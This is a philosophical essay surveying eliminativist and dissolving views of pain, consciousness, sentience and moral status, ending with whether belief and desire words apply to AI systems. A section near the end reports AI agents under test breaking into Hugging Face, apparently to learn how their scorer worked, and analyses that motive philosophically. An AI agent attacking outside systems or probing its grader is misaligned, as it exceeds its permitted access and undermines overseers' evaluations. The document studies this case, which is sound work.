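The two systems Hardcastle describes both contribute to the same pain, so they are not two kinds of pain. When someone burns a hand, the sensory system registers the damage and the inhibitory system affects how much it hurts. A car's speed likewise depends on both the accelerator and the brake, but we don't need to give up the word "speed". If every pain involved these two systems in the same way, psychologists could make many generalisations about pain. Hardcastle may have shown that people have a crude idea of pain, but this does not show that the category should be abandoned.

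She also does not think that pain is a myth, despite her title. According to Times Higher Education's *All in the mind is not a diagnosis*, she is arguing against the idea that chronic pain with no known physical cause exists only in the mind. Her view gives doctors a reason to take such patients more seriously.

In *Pain Is Not a Natural Kind*, Corns (2012) argues that each pain results from its own combination of mechanisms, and that even narrower types of pain are not natural kinds. She still describes pains as "very real". In her 2020 book *The Complex Reality of Pain*, she argues that scientists should stop using the category of pain in their generalisations, a position Machery calls scientific eliminativism. By the four questions, this is close to dissolution. It goes further than Griffiths's proposal about emotion, because Griffiths expects psychologists to replace "emotion" with a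 few better categories, whereas Corns thinks that categories such as "thermal pain" are no better than "pain". She wants scientists to study the mechanisms and explain each pain by the ones that produced it.

Baetu objects that researchers need some generality. To find out whether a drug works, they have to give it to many people and compare the results, which makes sense only if those people have something in common. Corns could reply that these people might share a mechanism, such as a particular kind of inflammation. But researchers would still need to know whether the drug relieved pain, not only whether it reduced the inflammation.

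### Whether everyday speech would have to change

Corns thinks people can go on talking about pain whatever scientists do. She compares "pain" with "Sunday mornings". There is no science of Sunday mornings, but the category is useful for arranging brunch. Similarly, saying "I'm in pain" helps people get sympathy and medical attention, and protect an injured leg.

Gligorov thinks the change would spread beyond science. She argues that scientists would have a reason to give up the word "pain" only if they shared it with everyone else. If neuroscientists defined "pain" entirely by their own theory, as Lewis's account allows, everyday assumptions would not get in their way. They could call the same thing "shmain" without learning anything new. So a scientist who wants to drop "pain" must think that scientists have been studying the everyday category.

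Gligorov next argues that everyday talk of pain is an empirical theory, much as Churchland regards folk psychology, because people use it to make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. For example, we expect a man who walks into a glass door to cry out, and we expect rubbing his forehead to help. If a category is useful in an empirical theory only when it picks out a natural kind, and pain is not a natural kind, then "pain" is of little use in everyday life too. On this reasoning, Corns cannot confine the elimination to science.

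Corns and Gligorov therefore disagree mainly about whether an everyday category has to meet the same standard as a scientific one. Corns seems to have the better case. We can usefully predict that a café will be busier on a Sunday morning than on a Monday, even though Sunday mornings are not a natural kind. Similarly, a parent can rely on the generalisation that hot stoves hurt even if it does not apply to migraines.

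Gligorov wants people to keep the word "pain", and she argues that everyday ideas about pain are not fixed. Patients learn from doctors that arthritis is causing their knee pain, or how a drug relieves it, and they use this to explain other people's pains. If the everyday concept keeps changing as the science does, it need not hold the science back, and no one, scientists included, has to drop it.

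She supports this with evidence that expectations affect pain. In a study by Ulrike Bingel and colleagues (2011), the painkiller remifentanil was about twice as effective when people expected it to work, and less effective when they expected their pain to get worse. But a patient who hears that a drug is strong learns about the drug, and may keep the same concept of pain. A patient who learns about arthritis does learn about pain, but this does not make arthritis and migraine one kind of thing. If Corns is right about the biology, a well-informed patient would come to think that pains have little in common.

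The study may count more directly against Corns. "People feel less pain when they expect relief" is a scientific generalisation about pain. Her only test for a natural kind is whether the category is useful in such generalisations, so if this one holds for many types of pain, "pain" has some claim to be a natural kind. To reply, she would have to show that the effect varies too much between types of pain, or between people, for the generalisation to be useful.

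Coninx rejects a different premise, that a category without a single mechanism is useless to science. According to Gligorov, she thinks the neural systems behind different pains bear a family resemblance. Suppose one pain involves mechanisms A, B and C, another B, C and D, and a third D, E and F. No mechanism is common to all three, but each pain overlaps with at least one other, so what researchers learn about one may be a good guide to another. However, other experiences also overlap with pains, as the study of people without nociceptors suggests. Coninx therefore needs to say which resemblances matter, and the patient's own experience is an obvious place to start.

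### What would happen to patients' reports

If pains did not exist, just as demons do not, every patient who said "I'm in pain" would be wrong. None of these philosophers believes that, but some of them disagree about how much a doctor or researcher can learn from a true report of pain.

On Corns's view, the patient's report of pain is true and a good reason to help, but it reveals little about the cause. Two patients who each rate their pain at seven out of ten may have very different things wrong with them, and a researcher who averages their ratings may learn little about either. Coninx would let researchers compare such patients, provided they checked how similar the pains were. If "pain" disappeared from everyday speech as well, patients would need other words, perhaps for particular kinds of sensation or damage. Gligorov cites Colin Klein, who doubts that the everyday category is very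 useful in the clinic anyway, since people's reports vary so much. She proposes keeping the reports and expects them to become more informative as patients learn more about the body.

Baetu thinks that much of this dispute misunderstands the role of "pain" in research. Pain is what scientists are trying to explain, and they measure it by asking people. They do not posit it to explain something else, as chemists posited phlogiston. He cites a 1968 clinical definition of pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is". Researchers can check whether such reports are consistent, and whether they change when patients take painkillers, without first agreeing on a theory of pain.

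Everyday explanations that mention pain can be false even when the pain is real. Someone who touches a hot stove may think she pulled her hand away because it hurt, but the withdrawal is a reflex that occurs even in animals whose brains have been disconnected from the spinal cord.

Doctors have made serious mistakes by giving too little weight to patients' reports of pain. Dennett relates that in the 1940s some surgeons used curare as an anaesthetic, although it only paralyses the muscles. Their patients lay still and afterwards complained that they had been awake and in agony. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until a doctor took curare himself and confirmed what they had said.

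Dennett allows that reports of pain can be wrong. He imagines that after some treatment he can sit calmly through an hour of drilling at the dentist's. He might say that the drilling hurts as much as ever but he can now stand it, or that it hurts less. Introspection may not show which is correct. Unchanged early pain processing, with weaker effects on his memory and goals, would support the first description, while weaker early signals would support the second. But scientists could interpret the signals this way only if they had already learned, by asking people, which signals normally go with more intense pain.

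## Consciousness, denied or divided, and what follows morally

None of the philosophers who want to revise or break up the category of pain denies that people are in pain. Some philosophers come closer to denying this when they write about consciousness in general. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you smell coffee or stub a toe. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such states qualia or phenomenal properties. Illusionists hold that no mental state has these qualities.

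Other people who want to drop the concept of consciousness may instead think that the word covers several things, or that it is too vague for a question like "Is a bee conscious?" to have an answer. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for the common view that a creature matters morally because it is conscious.

### Denying that experience has a feel

Dennett argued in "Quining Qualia" (1988) that there are no qualia. According to Irvine and Sprevak, his argument is that philosophers take qualia to be private, impossible to put into words, independent of their relations to anything else, and directly known to the person who has them, and that nothing fits this description. Suppose a man likes strong red wine more than he used to. He cannot tell by introspection whether the sensation has changed or only his reaction to it, though this should be easy if he knew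 his qualia directly.

Many believers in qualia responded by dropping the extra requirements and claiming only that experiences have a felt character. Irvine and Sprevak try to extend Dennett's argument to this thinner notion. Suppose Lara wakes after a brain operation to find that things that used to look blue now look yellow. Either her qualia have changed, or they are the same and her memories of past colours have changed. Scans could show which parts of her brain the surgeon altered, but this would help only if she knew whether the felt experience comes before or after the brain consults memory, and she has no way to find that out. On this argument, if nobody could ever detect which qualia a person has, we have no reason to believe in them. Irvine and Sprevak themselves point out a weakness, which is that someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell the three colours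 apart at a single moment, without relying on memory.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares phenomenal properties to apparent telekinesis. If a man seemed to move objects by thought alone, we could revise physics to allow for it, explain it by known forces, or look for the trick. Frankish thinks we should look for the trick behind phenomenal properties. On his view, introspection detects complicated physical properties of our brain states, which he calls "quasi-phenomenal", and misrepresents them as simple feels. He borrows Georges Rey's comparison of us to a child in a dark cinema who takes the cartoon creatures to be real, partly because the child cannot see the separate frames.

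One of Frankish's arguments is that what people say about their experiences is no evidence of phenomenal properties if brain processes alone can explain it. In the same way, reports of UFOs are no evidence of UFOs if we can fully explain the reports without mentioning any UFOs. Even many philosophers who think phenomenal properties are not physical accept that brain processes alone can explain everything people say about their experiences. The argument does not work against someone who thinks the feel of an experience is a brain process, because that process may well cause the reports. Frankish replies that once such people give up the claim that feels are private, indescribable and so on, they cannot say what the word "feel" still means.

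Frankish is an eliminativist about phenomenal properties by the four questions that separate elimination from dissolution. He thinks that no experience has ever had such a property and that everyone who sincerely ascribes one is mistaken. His theory includes the physical causes of the mistake, much as neurology includes the seizures that people blamed on demons. He would still deny that phenomenal properties exist if all experiences were found to depend on one mechanism.

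Frankish accepts that the states philosophers describe as phenomenal are real and denies only that the description is correct, so he is not an eliminativist about conscious experience. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, which draws on his work up to 2025, adds that he regards conscious states as subjective in a psychological sense, because they embody the organism's own "take" on what is affecting it. His position on conscious experience is therefore closer to that of the people who identified light with electromagnetic radiation.

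### Whether an experience can differ from how it seems

The most common objection to illusionism is that experience cannot be an illusion. A stick in water can look bent when it is straight, but if it seems to me that I am in pain, then surely I am. John Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If seeming to have a greenish experience means having an experience with a greenish feel, nobody can seem to have one without having one. Illusionists mean instead that a person's introspection represents her as having a greenish experience, and that representation can be false, just as a fuel gauge can read full when the tank is empty. The objector will say that a false reading feels like nothing to the gauge, whereas our own case is plainly different. Frankish says the two sides disagree about exactly this,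 so the objection adds nothing to the realist's case.

Some realists answer that we are directly acquainted with our experiences rather than representing them, so there is no representation that could be wrong. Frankish objects that a person has to represent a pain to remember it, describe it or decide to avoid it, and that she could represent it wrongly. On his view, any certainty that acquaintance provides could not extend to anything she says or does. Beghetto (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Realist Dilemma* about a recent acquaintance theory by Anna Giustina, arguing that either the infallibility it offers is compatible with illusionism, or the theory no longer describes a way of knowing anything.

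This defence shows that illusionism is coherent but falls far short of showing that it is true. Illusionists still have to explain how a brain without phenomenal properties produces such a vivid impression of having them, and Irvine and Sprevak report Jesse Prinz's view that this may be as hard as explaining the properties themselves. They also have to explain how we can represent something nobody has ever encountered. We can think of Pegasus because we have encountered horses and wings, but a feel does not seem to have parts we could combine in this way. Frankish suggests that people combine an ability to recognise their own sensory states with a mistaken theory about them, as a believer at a séance might speak of "that kind of ectoplasm". This shows how a phrase could be meaningful and still refer to nothing, but it does not yet explain why the impression is so strong.

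### Inflating the concept

Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, accuses illusionists of refuting something that hardly anyone needs to believe in. He says they first claim that consciousness must have some doubtful property, such as being infallibly known or impossible to explain physically, then show that nothing has this property and conclude that there is no consciousness. Such an argument works for ghosts, because a ghost has to be immaterial. It would fail if someone used it to deny that there are heroes on the grounds that nobody is morally flawless, because a hero doesn't have to be.

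He partly blames the believers, who often claim both that consciousness obviously exists and that it has some remarkable property. He recommends defining it by examples instead: sights and sounds, emotions, sharp pains, vivid mental images. These have an obvious property in common, and he uses "consciousness" for that property, whatever its nature turns out to be. Similarly, if a sixteenth-century astronomer had thought of the Earth as the motionless centre of the universe, Copernicus would have shown him that he was wrong about the Earth, not that it didn't exist.

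Schwitzgebel reports that Frankish accepts that this definition picks out something real that both sides want to explain, but does not think it captures what realists mean by "phenomenal". So Schwitzgebel and Frankish agree that the states in the examples exist, but disagree about whether the doubtful properties are part of the concept. If Brown and Papineau are right, how people use the term does not settle this.

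Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that philosophers in these debates use "what it is like" as a technical phrase, and that there is no compelling evidence that people outside philosophy believe in phenomenal properties. If they do not, illusionists do not contradict common sense by denying that such properties exist. But illusionism would also be less interesting, because an illusion that affects mainly philosophers is unlikely to be built into everyone's brain, as Frankish suspects this one may be.

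Schwitzgebel's criticism seems fair when applied to anyone who concludes from such arguments that nobody is conscious. Frankish doesn't draw that conclusion, so the criticism applies more to his choice of words than to his theory. But the definition by example has a weakness too, because it assumes that the examples share a single property, which other critics of "consciousness" doubt.

### Dividing consciousness

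Ned Block distinguished two things that people mean by "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience. A state is access-conscious if the person can use its content to reason, speak and control their actions.

Block thinks felt experience and access can occur separately. One of his examples is George Sperling's 1960 experiment, which flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could usually name only four or five of the twelve, though they often said they had seen more. In another condition, a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, and people could then name about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so for a moment they must have had about nine letters available. Block concludes that people have a felt experience of more letters than they can access. His critics say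 the brain held the extra letters unconsciously.

This is hard to settle because any test has to rely on something the person can say or do, and therefore on access. Block has proposed finding a brain signal that accompanies clear cases of experience and then looking for it where people report nothing. But as Irvine and Sprevak observe, finding the signal without a report could mean either that the person had an unreported experience or that the signal is a poor sign of experience.

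Block has established that the word "consciousness" has two meanings, as "acid" does in chemistry, without denying that either sort of consciousness exists. This doesn't settle whether the word also covers two kinds of state, because if every felt state were accessible and every accessible state were felt, both definitions would apply to the same states.

Liz Irvine argued for a more thorough division in her 2012 book *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept*. Researchers who want to know whether someone consciously saw a shape have to measure it somehow, and she holds that their measures disagree in ways that no acceptable method can resolve. In a forced-choice test, a shape appears very briefly, a second image follows to mask it, and the person has to say whether a shape was there. From the answers, researchers calculate the person's sensitivity:

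*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a person says "yes" when there was a shape, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "yes" when there was none. The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose Ann says "yes" on 69 per cent of the trials with a shape and 31 per cent of those without. Ben is more cautious and says "yes" on 31 per cent and 7 per cent. Both have a *d′* of about 1, so the measure does not depend on how willing a person is to say "yes". That makes it stable, but it also means Ben counts as having the same visual awareness as Ann, although he denied seeing more than two-thirds of the shapes.

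Researchers can instead ask people what they experienced, but the answer depends on how they ask. Kristian Sandberg and colleagues, whose 2010 study Irvine and Sprevak cite, had people identify masked shapes. Some participants then rated how clearly they had seen the shape, some rated their confidence, and others bet money on their answer. The clarity ratings matched accuracy best, and the amount of perception that appeared unconscious varied with the scale. The measure also affects where neuroscientists find consciousness in the brain. They find it in early sensory activity when they use generous measures, and in later activity connected with attention when they use strict ones. Irvine thinks that the mechanisms identified this way have no more in common than any other assortment of perceptual and cognitive processes, and that researchers should use a separate term for what each test measures.

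Disagreement between measures is not enough to show that there are several kinds of consciousness. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings at the same temperature, but this didn't mean there were several kinds of temperature. If one test of consciousness is too generous and another too strict, both might be measuring the same thing badly. Irvine would answer that physicists could improve their thermometers by checking which designs gave consistent readings, whereas in her field the most consistent test implies that people have experiences they deny having. This is a good answer, but it gives more reason to doubt that there is one kind than to believe that there are many. Naming a separate phenomenon after each test also risks a mistake like assuming that mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different kinds of temperature.

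Irvine's view counts as dissolution by the four questions. On her view, people are conscious, they are often right when they say so, and psychologists would go on studying the same states under narrower names. If all the tests turned out to track one mechanism, her objection would no longer hold.

### When the question has no answer

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that consciousness does not exist, but relies on no experiments and no special theory of introspection. His argument runs roughly as follows:

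1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" something, are imprecise.
2. When people ask whether a computer program is conscious, they assume that there is a precise answer.
3. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could say, of the vast majority of things, whether and how far they have it.
4. Nobody could do this for consciousness on the usual definitions, so consciousness does not exist.

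Anthis illustrates this with an invented word. Someone draws several shapes, points to one and says, "That is a baltad." We cannot tell which of the other shapes are baltads, and if the speaker has no further rule in mind, no amount of research will help. He thinks each of us is in this position with "conscious". We can each point to our own mental life, but that does not tell us what else the word applies to.

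Anthis accepts that by this standard wetness, brightness and baldness do not exist either. He thinks the difference is that nobody supposes there is a hidden fact about whether a balding uncle is really bald. But most people would say this comparison counts against his definition of existence, since bald men certainly exist. It also reveals a gap in the argument, because a vague word can have many clear cases. We can sort most heads into bald and not bald without knowing exactly how few hairs it takes. Anthis needs the much stronger claim that the usual definitions classify nothing except oneself. The baltad is a convenient example because people have never used the word for anything else, whereas doctors and patients largely agree about who is awake and who is under an anaesthetic.

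Despite his conclusion, Anthis mostly answers like someone who wants to dissolve a category. He accepts that each person can truly point to his or her own experience. He would keep the word "consciousness" for now, but he expects researchers to replace it with more exact terms. His own list of these is reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour, mood-like states, complexity and integration. He also says the vagueness would hardly matter in practice if neuroscientists found a single circuit without which people report that everything is the same except that it no longer feels like anything to be them.

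In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, Tomasik (2015) first says that his eliminativism does not deny consciousness and only recommends more specific words, such as "globally available" for information that reaches the parts of the brain that control speech, memory and action. In a later section he writes that we are not conscious but only think we are. He is again rejecting consciousness as a metaphysically special thing, as he did earlier in the essay, though the later wording sounds like elimination. He thinks we should choose the words that cause the least confusion. In his view, we describe the same world whether we say that consciousness is a set of brain processes, that it does not exist, or that everything has a trace of it. Quine took much the same attitude to anger.

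### If no creature is sentient

"Sentience" can mean the capacity for any phenomenally conscious state, or only for pleasant and unpleasant ones. Many people think that sentience in one of these senses divides the creatures that matter morally from everything else. Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* explains the appeal of this view. We worry a lot about pain that a patient might feel during surgery. If an anaesthetic works, her brain may still enter states much like pain states, but we hardly worry about them, because we think she feels nothing.

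If illusionists are right, no creature has ever been sentient in this sense, so sentience cannot be the reason that anyone matters, but creatures could still matter for other reasons. Suppose a priest told a village to look after epileptics because demons were tormenting them. The villagers would lose that reason when they learned that there were no demons, but the epileptics would need as much care as before. Kammerer suggests that pain is bad because it frustrates the creature's desire for it to stop. We can describe desires by what they do, without mentioning how they feel. Levy (2020) similarly argues in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* that mental states which may lack phenomenal properties can do much to give a creature moral standing.

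Tomasik describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat without using the word "conscious". Alarm signals spread through its brain, its fear system floods its body with stress hormones, it searches for a way to escape, and its nervous system lays down lasting memories of the event. Reading this list, he feels almost as much empathy as when he thinks of the fish as being in agony. He admits that he was already committed to reducing suffering, and he does not know how other people would react. He also warns that people who look at brains purely as physical objects may start to value the most intricate ones instead of those that suffer.

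A critic could reply that torture is terrible because of how it feels, so if illusionism implies that torture does not really feel like anything, illusionism must be false. Kammerer notes that Brian Cutter made a related argument in 2017, using the moral importance of consciousness against reductive materialism, the view that conscious states are nothing over and above physical ones. Anthis dismisses this sort of reply, arguing that a belief is not true just because morality seems to need it. That dismissal is too quick, because the critic may be more certain that torture feels terrible than of any premise in the illusionist's argument. But Frankish agrees that a tortured person is in a real and dreadful state. He says that she misdescribes its nature, so the critic has to show that the misdescribed part is what made it dreadful.

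In an earlier paper, *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness*, Kammerer presses illusionists to say whether value depends on phenomenal properties at all. In his later paper, he adds that they cannot change their theory of consciousness and leave everything else unchanged. Much of our confidence that pain is bad comes from attending to our own pains, and if introspection misrepresents them, it may be wrong about their badness too. This is also a problem for his own proposal. A frustrated desire may seem to matter largely because frustration feels bad, and he would need another reason to think it matters.

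Kammerer thinks this problem arises equally for people who accept that phenomenal consciousness exists but say that it is a physical process which introspection partly misrepresents. He suspects that they and the illusionists are talking about the same brain states under different names. He keeps to this position in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), his reply to Leonard Dung's defence of the moral importance of sentience. If he is right, the moral difficulty comes from distrust of introspection, and denying that phenomenal consciousness exists adds little to it.

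### If there are several kinds, or no sharp line

If consciousness is divided into parts, the parts still exist, so people have to decide which one matters morally. If Block is right that there can be felt states without access, a patient under a light anaesthetic might feel pain that she could not report, remember or use in any way. Someone who thinks feeling matters should want her to have a stronger dose, but someone who thinks only access matters has no reason to. The surgical patients who were given only curare do not help us choose, because they could complain afterwards and so had access to their pain as well as feeling it.

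Irvine's division also makes the choice of test a moral matter. A hospital that relied on the more inclusive measures would find more suffering than one that relied on what patients said. We must also decide whether consciousness matters morally without pleasure or distress. A creature that saw colours but was never pleased or troubled by anything would be conscious, yet it is not obvious that anything could go well or badly for it. Experiments can show how often these capacities occur separately, but not which of them gives a creature a moral claim on us.

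If consciousness is vague, some creatures will be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. Kammerer gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that human consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the brain. Other species will have something similar but never quite the same, and no fact settles how similar it has to be to count as consciousness. We would have to decide whether to call a bee conscious, and he thinks it would be unacceptable for its moral standing to depend on how we decide to use a word.

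Kammerer's argument assumes that moral standing is all or nothing. Children become responsible for their actions gradually, so we hold older children more responsible than younger ones, although the law also needs a fixed age for some purposes. We could likewise give a bee's interests some weight if its brain resembles ours in the ways that matter. Kammerer recommends something like this for desires, which range from a bacterium's avoidance of a toxin, if that counts as a desire at all, to a parent's hope that a child will flourish.

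Both Anthis and Tomasik expect their views to lead people to care about more kinds of creature, including insects and simple artificial minds. Tomasik gives some weight even to plants and bacteria. Anthis thinks anyone who wants to exclude an animal will have to name a specific mental feature it lacks, rather than just say it isn't conscious. This would be an improvement, but naming a feature is easy. Someone who excludes bees because they cannot speak, for example, would still have to explain why speech matters.

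## Whether belief and desire words can apply to AI systems

Someone who excludes bees from moral concern because they cannot speak could not exclude large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the same reason. Developers train these networks on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and the trained networks can talk fluently about almost anything. People readily say that a chatbot thinks a plan will fail, or wants to help.

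Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a speaker describing the "beliefs" that language models report in medical decision tasks. An audience member objected that it isn't clear the models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This reply is a good reason to start with what we think about people's beliefs, though it doesn't show that language models have beliefs.

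### How each verdict carries over

According to eliminative materialism about belief, neither people nor machines have beliefs, because nothing meets the requirements built into the concept. The view therefore gives no special reason to deny beliefs to AI. A critic who says that a chatbot can't believe anything because it only multiplies matrices usually assumes that people have beliefs. That critic is not an eliminativist, and still has to explain what people have that the chatbot lacks.

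According to one argument for elimination, humans have no beliefs if beliefs must be separate causes and human memory works like Network A. But on the same assumptions, a robot whose memory had a separate node for each proposition might have beliefs. Most people would probably take this odd result as a sign that being a separate cause matters less to belief than Ramsey, Stich and Garon supposed.

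If belief divides into several kinds, we can't answer "Does it believe that?" until we know which kind the questioner means. Suppose a coding assistant writes that a program works and then spends an hour looking for the fault in it. The assistant may have the kind of state that people express in words without the kind that guides what they do, or the other way round. Someone who wants to dissolve the category would ask researchers to look for each kind separately. After that, no question would remain about whether the assistant really believed the program worked.

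### One sentence about a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published in August by the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answer keys.

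Each agent had to hack into some software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents had found a way to work out the flags without hacking, but they wrongly believed that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would check how they had obtained them.

About 700 agents took part, so the sentence is a summary, like saying that high rents motivated a protest. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the investigators looked at the reasons in the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works. The most common of several reasons was to learn how the scorer worked.

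An eliminativist takes the sentence to mean that the agents had a certain desire, so she thinks it is false, just as it would be if said of human burglars. She can still accept everything the investigators observed, and could say instead that text about the scorer usually came before the attacks. But that description leaves out what we could infer from a motive about how the agents would have acted in other circumstances.

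A fictionalist like Toon would say that the investigators are pretending that the agents had desires inside them, and that this pretence lets them make a genuine claim about the agents' condition.

An interpretivist thinks that to have a belief or desire is to behave in ways that make sense if one has it. On this view, the sentence is true if the motive explains the agents' conduct better than any rival explanation does. The case for the motive is fairly strong. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had a way to produce the flags, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

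A functionalist requires more than this for the sentence to be true. The agents must have contained states that played the role of a desire to understand the scorer and combined with beliefs about Hugging Face to produce the attack. The chain of thought is evidence of such states, and may be part of the mechanism, since the text the model writes becomes input for what it does next.

Someone who wants to dissolve the category of motives would probably accept the sentence as roughly true, then ask what "motivated" means. It could refer to the reason an agent wrote down, whatever actually steered its actions, or a tendency that training strengthened. Greenblatt's evidence is mainly about the reasons an agent wrote down. The students in the insomnia experiment also gave reasons for their bad nights, but if Storms and Nisbett were right, those reasons were not what kept them awake.

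All five could still make the same prediction. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained their flags. If the agents had known this, they could simply have handed the flags in, and most of them would have had little reason to attack anyone.

### Theories of belief that count some AI systems in

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which philosophical theories of belief and desire would apply to language agents, meaning language models inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records what each inhabitant observes, selects the memories that seem important and relevant, and has the language model write a plan from them. One inhabitant, who started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident,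 asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's results for belief are roughly these:

| Theory | What it takes to believe something | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true | Yes |
| Interpretivism | Behaving in ways that make sense for a rational agent with that belief | Yes |
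| Representationalism | Having an inner state with that content and the right causal powers | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | Having a state that fills the role described by the platitudes of folk psychology | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | Having a state that fills a role described by an empirical theory of human cognition | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | Having the right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | Borderline at best, unless they are conscious |

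The agreement among the first four theories is weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers developed them mainly with people in mind. A theory can fit people well but be too broad when applied to other things.

Applying representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that an agent's language of thought is English, because the sentences in its memory have content and affect what it does. They attribute beliefs to the whole agent, including the model that reads the memory. A sceptic could object that a shopping list also has content and affects what a shopper buys, yet doesn't believe that there is no milk. But the list is comparable only to the memory, which they don't claim has beliefs.

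Such an agent also meets the requirement that beliefs be separate better than Network A does. A programmer can delete the sentence about the car keys without changing the others. An agent in Inspector Clouseau's position would have one sentence about the hotel and another about the train. If the program retrieved only the sentence about the hotel, the agent must have reasoned from that one. If it retrieved both, however, which one the agent reasoned from would depend on what happened inside the language model, which stores information much as Network A does.

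It is harder to say whether belief and desire words apply to chatbots without such files. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find good support for the view that language models have inner representations, but leave open whether the models' tendencies to act are stable enough.

### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is a mistake to start from a theory of belief. Their argument has two premises:

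1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If we ask for the capital of France, for example, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Mental features come in networks. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions bring goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They leave consciousness aside, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

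Many people will object that the first premise assumes the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever reply that we learn that other people have minds the same way, by dealing with them, without examining their neurons. They also reject the common complaint that a chatbot is just autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just that, or that it is worthless.

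An eliminativist could accept the second premise and argue that, since answering a question requires beliefs and there are no beliefs, neither ChatGPT nor any teacher has ever answered one. She is more likely to deny that answering requires beliefs, just as eliminativists reject the objection that nobody can assert anything without believing it.

The links are also the weak point for people who accept beliefs. We learned them from human beings, in whom answering, knowing and wanting usually occur together, but they might not in a very different sort of system. For instance, a program could reliably answer questions about chemistry without having any lasting goals. Cappelen and Dever say only that the links are reasonable inferences, not necessary truths, but researchers would have to find out how reasonable they are for a machine.

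### Two ways to explain the behaviour away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two strategies for showing that language models have no mental states. In the first, which they call the robustness strategy, critics argue that a model lacks an ability if it fails when someone slightly rewords the problem. Similarly, a student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's probably hasn't understood arithmetic.

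Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but point out that they can have other causes. For example, language models were known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error may come from how it receives the text rather than how it reasons. People also make odd mistakes, and nobody concludes from these that they can't reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, though Noah built the ark.

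The robustness strategy also requires deciding which human features matter, which is the old problem of weighing platitudes applied to machines. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, but if it only tends to accompany human beliefs, a system could have beliefs without it.

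The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, appeals to how a model came about or how it works. A critic might say that a model isn't reasoning because it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation rules out the mental one only if the two compete and it is the better explanation. An account of someone's neurons doesn't usually compete with the explanation that she wanted coffee. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, so a system that learns to predict well may have to learn to reason. The next-word explanation is also uninformative, because it fits whatever the model produces. Someone who says that a model can track what other people believe, by contrast, is predicting that it will succeed on new problems.

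They concede that some explanations of this sort do compete. Training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model outputs "I am in pain", and the same surely applies to "I believe". Such output is therefore poor evidence of belief, even if the model's success on unfamiliar problems is better evidence.

Some critics argue instead that models have the wrong kind of history. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model's text cannot express an intention to communicate, because the model never shared thoughts with a listener during training. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may have learned to represent what people think and want, especially if developers trained it further on people's judgments of its replies. They add that nobody knows whether understanding requires a particular history.

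Their own view, "modest inflationism", is that we can attribute mental states to language models when a plausible account of those states requires little of a system. They think belief and desire qualify, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. Their example of such an account is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, on which a belief is roughly an inner representation with the right causes and effects. They call this kind of state an "F-belief". Even if human belief involves more than this, they say, an F-belief is a real mental state and not just a product of their definition.

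This resembles dissolution more than they acknowledge. Someone who wanted to break up "belief" might propose a narrower category like F-belief. That category would have to meet the standard that Machery and Weiskopf discuss, so psychologists would need to find generalisations that hold for the F-beliefs of both people and machines. If ordinary belief requires more than F-belief, "ChatGPT believes that Paris is in France" could be false even though the model has the corresponding F-belief.

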